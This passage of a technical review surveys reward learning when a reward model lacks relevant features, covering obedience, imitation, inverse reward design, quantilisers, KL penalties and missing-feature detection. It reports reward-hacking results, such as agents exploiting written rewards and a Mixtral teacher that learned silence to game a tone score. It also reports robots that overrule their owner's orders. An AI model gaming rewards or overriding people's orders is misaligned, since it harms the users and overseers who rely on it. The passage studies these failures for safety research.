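The main objection to learning from raw data is that a flexible network worsens the problem Ng and Russell identified, which is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Zeng and colleagues note that comparisons don't generally determine a single reward either. Some differences between these rewards are harmless. For example, adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no comparison, and developers can remove this ambiguity by fixing the score of one reference answer. Other differences can cause harm, because two networks can rank every pair that people compared the same way but give different scores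 to a kind of behaviour that nobody saw, and optimisation may then favour that behaviour. A short list of features limits such differences, because a few weights determine the reward everywhere.

Supporters of pretrained models reply that pretraining narrows the choice of reward functions. A pretrained network already distinguishes laptops from tables and polite answers from long ones, so a small change is enough to make its reward depend on one of these features. A reward based on an arbitrary pattern of pixels would take more training to learn. Xie and colleagues' results give this some indirect support, since Qwen3-8B already judged answers fairly well without their rubric. ROBOMETER's results are weaker evidence, because several of the systems it outperformed also start from pretrained models.

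But pretraining doesn't narrow the choice to one reward. Movva and colleagues used embeddings of 1,536 numbers. If answers can vary along all of these dimensions, it takes at least 1,536 independent ratings to determine even a linear reward exactly. Developers also usually train the representation together with the score, which lets even more rewards fit the data. Pretraining makes some rewards easier to learn than others, which helps when the easier ones are right. But a pretrained network may, like GPT-4o, more readily attribute the owner's detour to the laptop than to the wet varnish.

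### Richer representations and people who disagree

A richer representation lets a reward model distinguish between answers that a coarser one treats as identical. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) examine what happens when the comparisons come from many people.

Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can reproduce this cycle. Under the Boltzmann model, A is preferred to B two thirds of the time only if A's reward is 0.69 higher than B's. B's reward must likewise be 0.69 higher than C's, and C's 0.69 higher than A's, but all three can't be true at once.

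A representation that doesn't distinguish A from C hides the cycle, but any reward built on it must predict an even split between them. Dong and colleagues prove that the reward model's avoidable error always divides into two parts. The embedding loss arises because the representation discards differences between answers, and the agreement cost arises because no single reward fits the preferences that remain visible. Richer representations reduce the embedding loss but can increase the agreement cost by exposing more cycles.

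The researchers saw this pattern in synthetic data and in real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. Total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size, and they concluded that the best size depends on the dataset.

The best reward built on a richer representation fits the pooled preferences at least as well as the best one built on a coarse representation, because it can ignore the extra distinctions. In the example with three answers, the lowest possible error is about 0.057 per pair with either representation. That error is all embedding loss when the representation treats A and C as the same, and all agreement cost when it doesn't. So where the total rose with size in the experiments, the likely cause is how the researchers fitted the rewards. Hiding a distinction also doesn't remove the disagreement between people.

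Dong and colleagues also studied repeated training, in which the answers shift towards those that the current reward favours. They found no guarantee that this reduces either part of the error, and the total error increased over ten rounds on synthetic data.

The loss of agreement arises from pooling the choices of people who want different things. A single owner whose choices follow the Boltzmann model exactly produces no cycles, so by this measure she loses nothing by using a representation that keeps every distinction.

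## The third view: fall back on demonstrations and human orders

The first two approaches end with a machine that maximises an inferred reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the reward leaves out something that matters, optimising it harder can make the outcome worse. Some researchers conclude that a machine that cannot represent what the person wants shouldn't optimise a reward.

Such a machine can fall back on people by collecting new demonstrations and fitting a new reward to the raw state, as in deep IRL. Or it can stop inferring a reward and copy what people do or obey what they say. The third view favours copying and obeying, and several methods combine them with limited optimisation.

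### When obedience beats inference

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which a person gives a robot an order at every step and the robot decides whether to carry it out. They share a reward function, but only the person knows its weights θ. The robot can learn about θ from her orders, which follow the Boltzmann model and are therefore sometimes wrong. The paper's β is the reciprocal of the one used in this report, so its usual value of 2 corresponds to 0.5 here. In the simple version that the paper analyses, no step affects later ones.

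They compare a blindly obedient robot with one that estimates θ from the orders and takes whichever action its estimate favours. The autonomy advantage is the average extra reward the second robot earns:

Δ = average of (reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action)

Δ is zero for a robot that always obeys, so a robot can only gain an advantage by sometimes disobeying.

Suppose the coffee robot's owner has put her laptop away, and two paths differ only in lowness, which is 1 on the lower path and 0 on the higher one. Her weight on lowness is 1, and with β = 1 she orders the lower path 73% of the time, so an obedient robot gets an average reward of 0.73. A robot that has learned her weights always takes the lower path and gets a reward of 1, so its autonomy advantage is 0.27.

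Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot's model of the person is right, acting on its average estimate of θ never does worse in expectation than obeying her, and does better unless her orders are always optimal. The eventual advantage is larger when her orders are less reliable, but it takes longer to reach because each order gives the robot less information.

A missing feature can turn this advantage into a loss. Suppose the robot has no laptop feature, and its owner earlier chose many times between the original paths A and B with the laptop on the table. She ordered the higher path, A, 73% of the time. The two paths differ in lowness by 0.2 and are equally upright, so the robot can fit her orders only with a weight of −5 on lowness. Once the laptop is gone, the robot takes the higher path whatever she orders and earns 0. Its autonomy advantage is now −0.73.

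In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, features vary independently, so a missing feature doesn't distort the other weights in this way. Even so, robots that lacked features sometimes did worse than obedient ones, because they overruled orders that the person had given for reasons the robots couldn't represent. They also obeyed less often than a robot with the right features, while robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often but still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage.

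A small example shows how a missing feature leads to disobedience. A robot chooses among three actions, whose two features have values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the two weights add up to s, the actions earn −s, 0 and s. The third action is best when s is positive, the first is best when s is negative, and all three tie when s is 0. No weights make the middle action better than both others, so the robot never has a reason to obey an order to take it.

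The owner may have a good reason for that order, for example because only the middle path avoids her laptop. But the Boltzmann model gives the middle action a probability of at most one third, whatever the weights. If she orders it every time, the robot's best explanation is that she chooses at random.

Extra features make such cases rarer, because the robot can explain an order with more combinations of weights. Milli and colleagues therefore think too many features are far better than too few. But their simulated features are independent, so the simulations don't show the harm that spurious correlations can do when the feature list is long.

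They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, the robot uses maximum likelihood to find the weights that make that order most probable, treating it as if it were the first. It then checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the same action. If any weights make the ordered action best, this method finds them, so a robot with the right features should pass nearly every check. A robot that fails too often stays obedient from then on. In the simulations, the trial improved results when features were missing and did not worsen long-run results when no features were missing.

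Another benefit of maximum likelihood is that a wrong guess about β doesn't change which action looks best. The probability of an order depends only on the product β × θ, so a wrong guess only rescales the weights.

The trial can miss small gaps in the list of features. With ten actions and nine features that vary independently, every action is the best under some set of weights, so a robot that lacks one feature out of ten could explain each order on its own. To detect the problem, it would have to compare the orders with one another or estimate its situational confidence, the β that best explains a given piece of feedback.

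Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience until they have better models of people, but they don't want robots to obey blindly forever. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. Their evidence comes entirely from proofs and simulated people, whose mistakes follow the Boltzmann model, and they acknowledge that real people's mistakes don't follow it.

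### Copying and its errors

A robot that has learned to copy demonstrations can work alone, unlike an obedient robot, which needs someone to give it orders. The simplest form of imitation, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict which action the demonstrator would take in each state, and the robot takes that action. Like a reward network, this network can respond only to what its input contains, so it cannot copy a detour around a laptop if it receives only the arm's joint angles.

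Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that the errors a robot makes when copying a demonstrator can compound. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Imitation breaks this assumption because the robot's actions affect which states it sees next. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) calls this mismatch covariate shift. The robot trains on states the demonstrator visited, but its performance depends on the states it visits itself.

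Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of a wrong move at each step as long as it stays in states that the demonstrator visited. Over 100 steps, that would mean about 0.1 wrong moves if errors didn't compound. But one wrong move may take the arm somewhere the demonstrator never went, where the robot has no examples to copy. In the worst case, every later move is wrong too. An error at the first step then costs 100 moves, an error at the second costs 99, and so on. The expected total is at most

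0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 5.05

For a 200-step task, the same sum is 20.1, so doubling the task's length roughly quadruples the error. Ross and Bagnell's bound also grows with the square of the task's length.

They propose two algorithms that train over several rounds and gradually shift control from the expert to the learned policy, the robot's rule for choosing actions, so the robot also trains on states that its own mistakes lead to. Both algorithms have stronger guarantees than plain copying and did better in tests on a 3D racing game and *Mario Bros.* However, the expert has to remain available during training.

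A robot that copies the demonstrator perfectly does only as well as she does. In the example without the laptop, it would take the lower path 73% of the time and earn 0.73, like the obedient robot. A robot that always took her most frequent action would avoid her random slips, but it would repeat her consistent mistakes and never find a better path that she doesn't use. To do better than she does, a robot needs some measure of which behavior is better.

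### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the designer's reward function, but the robot doesn't follow it literally. In the paper's main example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works in all her tests. None of the tests contains lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it, and a robot that follows her reward function literally may drive through lava.

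Inverse reward design (IRD) assumes that Alice tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings she had in mind. Let Φ̃ be the average feature totals of the behaviour that her written reward produces in those settings. If her true weights are θ, then

P(written reward | θ) ∝ exp(β × θ · Φ̃)

where a higher β means that she is better at designing rewards. The robot combines this with Bayes' rule to infer θ. Every path in Alice's tests has a lava total of 0, so the lava weight has no effect on the formula. Her written reward therefore carries no information about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

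An exact calculation would have to include every other reward that Alice could have written and the behaviour each would produce. In one of the approximations that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the robot runs ordinary IRL as if it had seen β demonstrations with the feature totals Φ̃.

The robot's uncertainty makes no difference if it maximises the average reward. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. The direct route has 6 steps and crosses 2 cells of lava, while the detour has 10 steps and avoids the lava. The robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. The total reward for the direct route is then −26, −6 or 14, an average of −6, and the total for the detour is always −10. A robot that maximises the average therefore drives through the lava. IRD instead picks the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour.

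Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which route has the best worst case. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results when they measured each feature relative to its average total in training.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method, IRD, in Lavaland, a grid with four types of terrain, where 5% of the cells in each test map were lava. With IRD, the robot entered lava much less often than when it took the reward literally. IRD also helped when two sensors classified every training cell the same way, but one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as a target. The robot headed for cells that both sensors classified as targets.

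In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature and received 50 raw numbers for each cell. The designer's reward was a linear function of these numbers, fitted to samples of dirt, grass and targets. The robot still avoided lava about as well as before, because many linear functions that fit the samples also penalised lava. All methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier was fairly likely to label some lava as a target.

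IRD therefore mainly protects against underspecified features. It can help with a feature missing from the designer's list only if the feature shows up in the raw state and at least one reward the robot considers can penalise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect IRD to fail if, for instance, the robot sees terrain only as red, green and blue values and its reward must be linear in them, because no such reward is likely to capture what Alice wants. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), IRD also assumes the robot knows which rewards Alice could have chosen and what behaviour each would produce.

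A robot that cautiously avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that robots will need to ask designers follow-up questions in such cases.

### Choosing from the best ordinary actions

IRD reasons about which rewards the designer might have meant, so it needs a set of candidate rewards that includes roughly the right one. A quantiliser does not need such a set. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by the proxy reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the distribution, and as q approaches 0 it tends towards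 choosing the highest-scoring action in the distribution.

Suppose the coffee robot has 1,000 equally likely paths of the kind its owner might demonstrate. One of them crosses the wet varnish, which is not included in the robot's reward function. With q = 1%, the robot picks at random from the ten highest-scoring paths. In the worst case, the bad path is one of these ten, and the robot takes it 10% of the time. If the bad path has the highest score, a robot that maximises the reward takes it every time.

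The same limit holds for any harm that can be expressed as a cost of zero or more. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the original distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. The quantiliser keeps only a fraction q of the original probability and scales it up to 1, so Q(a) is at most D(a) / q. For a cost c(a) that is never negative,

average cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1 / q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

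If ordinary behaviour causes harm 0.1% of the time, a quantiliser with q = 1% causes it at most 10% of the time. This bound holds even if nobody specifies the harm or gives the robot a feature for it. But at q = 0.1% the bound rises to 100%, so it no longer limits the harm.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. Carey divides the true reward into the part that the designer wrote down and an implicit part that was left out. If the implicit part can only lower the reward, as harm does, and averages at least −k in the demonstrations, then it averages at least −k / q under a quantiliser. A quantiliser gives the best guarantee of this kind among strategies that never multiply an action's original probability by more than 1 / q.

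The guarantee weakens if the implicit part can also be positive. For example, half of the demonstrated paths might have an implicit reward of 10 and the other half −10. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless, but the paths with the highest written reward may all come from the half with −10. If implicit benefits can be arbitrarily large, a quantiliser has no guarantee, and only pure imitation has one.

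Carey tested quantilisers on three modified games. In one, the written reward was how far a simulated one-legged hopper leaned forward, while the true reward depended on how long it stayed up and how far it moved. Programs trained only on the written rewards exploited them in all three games, and the quantilisers achieved higher true rewards than these programs. A quantiliser with q = 1% did substantially better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game.

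Pinball was the one game in which the theory guaranteed a quantiliser's performance. Carey points out that his programs only approximated the ideal quantiliser, because they had samples of the demonstrators' behaviour, not the full distribution. There were 380 recorded pinball games, so the best 1% would be about four games.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) found a clearer benefit on a small grid. Goal tiles were worth 0.9, and a faulty tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. An ordinary reinforcement learner spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantiliser observed a similar reward but earned a much higher true one, although its results varied more. The best threshold for a good enough reward depended on the number of goal tiles, which a designer may not know in advance.

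Repeated choices also weaken the bound. If a robot quantilises five successive decisions separately with q = 10%, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as in the original behaviour. Treating the whole sequence as one choice avoids this, but then the robot needs a distribution over complete sequences of actions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and when common actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

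### Penalising departures from a copied policy

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the model for moving away from the copied policy, which is the model as it was after learning to imitate human text. The usual measure of the distance between the new policy π and the copied policy π₀ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / π₀(a))

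If the copied policy gives an answer with probability 1 in 1,000 and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the copied policy gives that answer with probability 0, the divergence is infinite, so no finite limit on the divergence allows the new policy to give it.

A KL limit protects less against rare harms than a quantiliser does. A quantiliser with q = 1% has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, from the original distribution. If harm originally occurs 0.1% of the time, that quantiliser raises it to at most 10%, but another policy with the same divergence can raise it to about 75%.

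The penalty also depends on how confident the copied policy is. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) studies copied policies that predict an average action and a variance around it. For a given departure from the average, the penalty is inversely proportional to the variance, so reducing the variance from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the penalty ten times larger. In experiments, very small variances made training unstable and slowed or prevented learning, although the average actions were accurate.

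*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) addresses the opposite error, a copied policy that rules out too little. Developers want to keep the machine close to people they trust, but they can only keep it close to a learned predictor of those people. Suppose the owner never carries a mug over her laptop. A predictor trained on few demonstrations might still give this a probability of 0.1%. A robot that follows the predictor exactly incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the owner is infinite because it sometimes does something she never does.

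Optimisation makes this worse, because the robot can search for high-scoring actions to which the predictor gives a low but nonzero probability. Cohen and colleagues use an idealised predictor that includes every computable model of the person and gives more weight to models with shorter programs. Each model has a counterpart that fits the past data equally well, because the two make the same predictions until some event that has never happened. After that event, the counterpart predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward.

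If the change in behaviour adds 20 bits to the program, the second model has about a millionth of the first one's weight. After the event, a machine can adopt that behaviour for a total penalty of about 14 nats, however long the behaviour lasts. The written reward might be just a sum of points, which takes very little code. Cohen and colleagues worry about this because, with a flawed reward, the policies that earn nearly the maximum may be the dangerous ones.

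Collecting more demonstrations helps little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so the simplest one left takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral, which played a teacher talking to a student. The teacher earned reward when another program judged the student's replies positive in tone, and a fixed KL budget limited how far it could depart from the original model over the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies counted as neutral, and each earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL penalty came at the start, and continuing to say nothing added very little to it. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently.

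A policy that always did something the original model does once in about 22,000 conversations would diverge from that model by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the teacher probably departed further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5-Turbo compared transcripts and chose the original model's over the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

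The experiment supports part of the argument, since Mixtral gave a simple behaviour, silence, enough probability for reinforcement learning to exploit it. But Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that maximising the reward is not what makes silence simple, so the result doesn't confirm that near-optimal behaviour is usually simple. The experiment also produced only a rude teacher, which is far from catastrophic, and their theorem concerns an idealised predictor that no computer can run.

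Limiting the total variation distance instead would not solve the problem. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that under this limit only reward-maximising actions can become more likely, even if the copied policy matches the person perfectly.

Their own proposal changes the predictor so that it keeps every model of the person that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose three plausible models give probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 to carrying the mug over the laptop, and 1, 0.9 and 0.7 to going round it. The lowest values are 0 and 0.7, which add up to 0.7, so the robot asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

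If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, a KL limit based on this cautious predictor is at least as strict as one based on the person herself. The robot's requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody yet has a practical way to compute such a predictor, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend approximating it with a handful of networks when a mistake could be catastrophic. The guarantee also depends on the predictor having the information the person acts on. If the owner steers around wet varnish that the predictor cannot detect, none of its models describes her correctly.

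## Can a learner tell that a feature is missing?

Methods that add features need a way to detect that one is missing. In FERL, the robot asks for feature traces only when its existing features fail to explain a push. A robot that falls back on obedience also needs a reason to stop relying on its own estimate, such as a bad result in Milli and colleagues' trial period. In their 2020 paper, Bobu and colleagues point out that any model of a reward, however complex, can fail to capture why a person acted. This applies even to models learned from raw data, which have no feature list to be incomplete. Standard training also does not reveal when a network's input leaves out something that matters, such as wet varnish.

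### Comparing a push with the smallest equivalent push

Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate its situational confidence, the β that best explains a piece of feedback. For corrections, they assume that people don't push harder than they need to. When the owner pushes the arm, the robot calculates how the push changes the features on its list, and then finds the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. If her push was much larger, she probably wanted something else as well. The estimate is

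β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where u is her push, u\* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of directions in which she can push, and λ is how strongly the model assumes she avoids effort.

Suppose the robot's only feature is height, the arm can be pushed in two directions, and λ is 1. The owner pushes the arm down with a strength of 5 and accidentally sideways with a strength of 1. The squared size of this push is 25 + 1 = 26. A push of 5 straight down would have had the same effect on height, with a squared size of 25. The difference is 1, so β is 2 / 2 = 1. Later she pushes the arm sideways, away from her laptop, with a strength of 5 and down with a strength of 1. The squared size is again 26, but a push of 1 straight down would have had the same effect on height, with a squared size of 1. The difference is now 25, so β falls to 2 / 50 = 0.04.

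These values mean little on their own, because λ is arbitrary. The researchers therefore recorded pushes by people whom they had told which feature to correct, and measured how β was distributed when the robot had that feature and when it didn't. The robot uses these distributions to estimate the probability p that its features explain a new push, and updates its weights by

new θ = old θ + α × p × (Φ(τ′) − Φ(τ))

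This rule multiplies FERL's weight update by p, so a push that would have changed a weight by 0.4 changes it by only 0.04 if p is 0.1.

### A joint belief from demonstrations

When learning from demonstrations, the robot assigns a probability to every combination of weights θ and reliability β, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. All the candidate weight vectors have length 1. Predictions depend only on β × θ, so if the lengths could vary, β would not measure confidence.

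Suppose there are three paths. Path A is low but indirect, path B is direct but high, and path C is neither low nor direct. Lowness and directness are each 1 or 0. The robot considers two possibilities, that only lowness matters or that only directness matters, and three values of β. All six combinations start out equally likely. The Boltzmann model then gives these probabilities:

| Demonstrations | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 | Only lowness matters |
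| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path A, once | 27% | 32% | 41% | 78% |
| Path A, three times | 6% | 16% | 78% | 97% |
| Path C, once | 60% | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Path C, three times | 78% | 22% | 0% | 50% |

If the owner keeps choosing path A, the robot becomes more confident that she cares about lowness. If she keeps choosing path C, perhaps because it is the only one that avoids her laptop, the robot learns nothing about the weights, and its belief shifts to the lowest β, which treats her choices as the most random. Someone choosing at random would be unlikely to demonstrate the same path three times, so the low β is a sign that the list of features is incomplete.

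In their experiments, Bobu and colleagues used 19 weight vectors, nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and 1,500 sampled trajectories in place of all possible paths.

### Tests with a robot arm

Twelve people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which these features could not express, confidence was low for every set of weights.

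The method was less reliable in two other cases. After the researchers changed the starting position, some of the paths that avoided the participant's body also stayed clear of the laptop. The robot inferred from one such demonstration, with high confidence, that the goal was to avoid the laptop. In the other case, the researchers asked for paths close to the table. The feature adds up the distance to the table over the whole path, so the best path drops to the tabletop immediately, but most people lowered the cup gradually. Single demonstrations therefore looked noisy even though the feature was on the robot's list. The robot found the right weights only when it combined all 12 demonstrations.

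To test corrections, another 12 people each pushed the arm to change one feature. β was significantly higher when the robot had that feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at a missing feature also changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would infer preferences that nobody had.

Bobu and colleagues then ran a user study with 12 participants, 10 of whom had a technical background. The participants corrected either the height of a cup or its tilt, and the robot had the relevant feature in half the tasks. The researchers compared a robot that estimated β with one that used a fixed value. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two performed about equally well.

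How a robot should respond to low confidence depends on the task. If it is working with a person, it can stop and ask her what she meant. If it is doing a job near her, it can ignore the correction, or learn less from it, as in the user study. None of this teaches the robot about the laptop, but it avoids making its existing weights worse. The robot can then ask for feature traces. It also needs a threshold for low confidence, which Bobu and colleagues suggest setting with a few simulated trajectories.

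### Features that people neglect

A feature on the list may also be underspecified because the owner neglected it in her demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues detect neglected features by how much they vary between demonstrations, since such features tend to vary widely.

What counts as a lot of variation differs between features, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who care about a feature and others who ignore it. Suppose the observed spread in laptop distance is six times as likely if the demonstrator ignores the laptop as if they care about it. If the robot initially assigned equal probability to both, the probability that the demonstrator ignores the laptop is now 6/7, or about 86%. The robot evaluates all features together, so there are 16 possible sets of ignored features to consider when there are four features, and 256 when there are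 eight.

Irrelevant features also vary widely, so the robot first asks a language model which features a typical person would care about. It then tells the owner, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns the weights, it treats her first demonstrations as unreliable about the laptop and the new ones as reliable.

In simulation, this worked better than asking about random features. A study with 12 people and a real robot arm tested the explanations. Each participant gave new demonstrations after a bare request, after watching the robot perform the task, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 on average after an explanation. It fell by 0.018 after a bare request and by 0.016 after people watched the robot. These differences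 are significant but small. They reflect both the explanation and the extra weight given to the named feature, which only the explanation justified. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether the robot could detect the neglected feature.

*Asking Smarter Questions* uses the same diagnosis to choose comparisons. Merker and colleagues sort the features into three groups, and the group determines what the robot believes about a feature's weight before it asks anything:

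| Group | Example | Starting belief about the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well taught | Uprightness | The estimate from the demonstrations |
| Underspecified | Laptop distance | No value favoured over another |
| Irrelevant | Distance to an apple | Close to 0 |

How close the weight is to 0 depends on the language model, which classifies each feature ten times. Suppose the weights of the well-taught features have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model classifies the apple as irrelevant nine times out of ten, the apple's weight gets a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.105.

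The robot then picks the comparison from which it expects to learn the most about the weights. Since it is most uncertain about the underspecified features, it tends to choose two paths that differ in them. It can also tell the owner to concentrate on those features when she answers.

Standard active learning picks comparisons in the same way but starts from whatever the demonstrations suggest, including their errors. Merker and colleagues compared the two in 20 simulated cases, which varied the scene and the one or two features that were underspecified. On average, the new starting belief led to a reward that was 13.0% better after five comparisons and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four comparisons in a scene where the arm carried a sharp utensil and both the distance to a person and the direction of the point were underspecified.

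The simulations also revealed two weaknesses. The robot sometimes classified a well-taught feature as underspecified and discarded what the demonstrations had shown about it, so it started with a worse reward than if it had classified the feature correctly. When only one feature was underspecified, telling the simulated person to focus on it helped at first but later made the reward worse, because answers about laptop distance alone don't show how to balance it against uprightness.

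In a study with 12 people, the starting belief and the explanations each improved the reward, and using both worked best. However, the researchers supplied the correct sorting and simulated the initial demonstrations, so the study shows how useful a correct diagnosis is but not how often a robot would make one.

Neither method can flag wet varnish if the candidate list doesn't include it, because a robot can measure variation only in features it can compute. The robot may also flag the wrong feature. If an owner steers around a different wet patch each day, she will pass her laptop at different distances, so the robot may ask about the laptop. The language model's filter also makes unusual preferences harder to detect. The prompt in *Asking Smarter Questions* tells the model to mark a feature as irrelevant when its importance is unclear, so if this owner cares about the apple, the robot initially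 assumes she doesn't.

### Differences that people overlook

A person can also neglect something when she compares two options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are about equally good from those that are hard because an important difference is difficult to notice. His model gives the log-odds that she picks the better option as

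log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in reward she would see if she thought it through, β is her attention to this comparison, and η is a tendency to pick one option for other reasons, such as its position on the screen.

Suppose η is 0. If Δ is 0.2 and β is 1, the log-odds are 0.2, and she picks the better option 55% of the time. The same is true if Δ is 4 and β is 0.05. The first pair is nearly a tie, while the second might be a good answer and a fluent one with a serious error. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and default tendencies, so collecting more choices only gives a better estimate of the 55%.

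Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when a majority answers each comparison correctly. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A's advantages are hard to notice, so the log-odds that people prefer A are only 0.1 against either B or C. B is easier to tell from C, so the log-odds that people prefer B to C are 0.5. If all three pairs are equally common, the standard reward model gives A about 0.27, B about 0.33 and C 0. It ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

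Such data contain a warning sign, a milder form of the preference cycles that Dong and colleagues study. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back add up to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.5, but they would add up to 0 if rewards were fixed and attention were constant. Xing looked for this pattern in 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena. Even the best-fitting set of scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, compared with the 2.5% he would expect from sampling noise (p = 0.008). The effect was small, and it weakened when he counted ties as half a win for each model. He also notes that pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce the same pattern.

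This test could help a robot interpret a poor fit. It gives each option its own score, so a missing feature does not by itself make the loops inconsistent. If the loops are consistent but no weights on the listed features reproduce the choices, the list is more likely to be incomplete. The test cannot rule out a steady bias, such as a liking for familiar formats, and it requires someone to compare the same few options many times.

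Xing also recommends recording how long people take to answer. He analysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The task tested perception, and it doesn't show that response times would reveal an error that people failed to notice in an answer.

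### Missing features and erratic people

A detector based on β flags feedback that the known features explain poorly, so it misses cases in which they explain the feedback well for the wrong reason. Suppose the owner pushes the cup straight down to keep it clear of a hanging lamp, and the robot has a feature for height but none for the lamp. The smallest push that would change the height by the same amount is the one she gave, so the robot's confidence is as high as possible.

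Bobu and colleagues consider this their biggest limitation, and they expect it to be worse for more expressive models. A neural network that computes the reward from the raw state can fit almost any single demonstration, even if the laptop is not in its input, so its confidence will rarely be low. They expect that a large and varied set of feedback would eventually rule out every wrong explanation. A stricter check for a flexible network is to fit the reward to part of the feedback and test whether it predicts the rest, including feedback from days when the objects were in different places.

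A learner can also make the opposite error and infer that a feature is missing when confidence is low only because the person was careless, tired or unable to move the arm as she wanted. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. For example, the participants who lowered the cup gradually looked unreliable only because their behaviour didn't match the feature's formula.

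*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which represents all her reasoning and biases and turns R into behaviour. A machine observes only the behaviour, and any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Suppose the owner always steers around her laptop. She may want to protect it and plan well. She may want to wreck it but plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what would wreck it. Or she may want nothing and steer around laptops out of habit.

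Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't help. Whatever the machine does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

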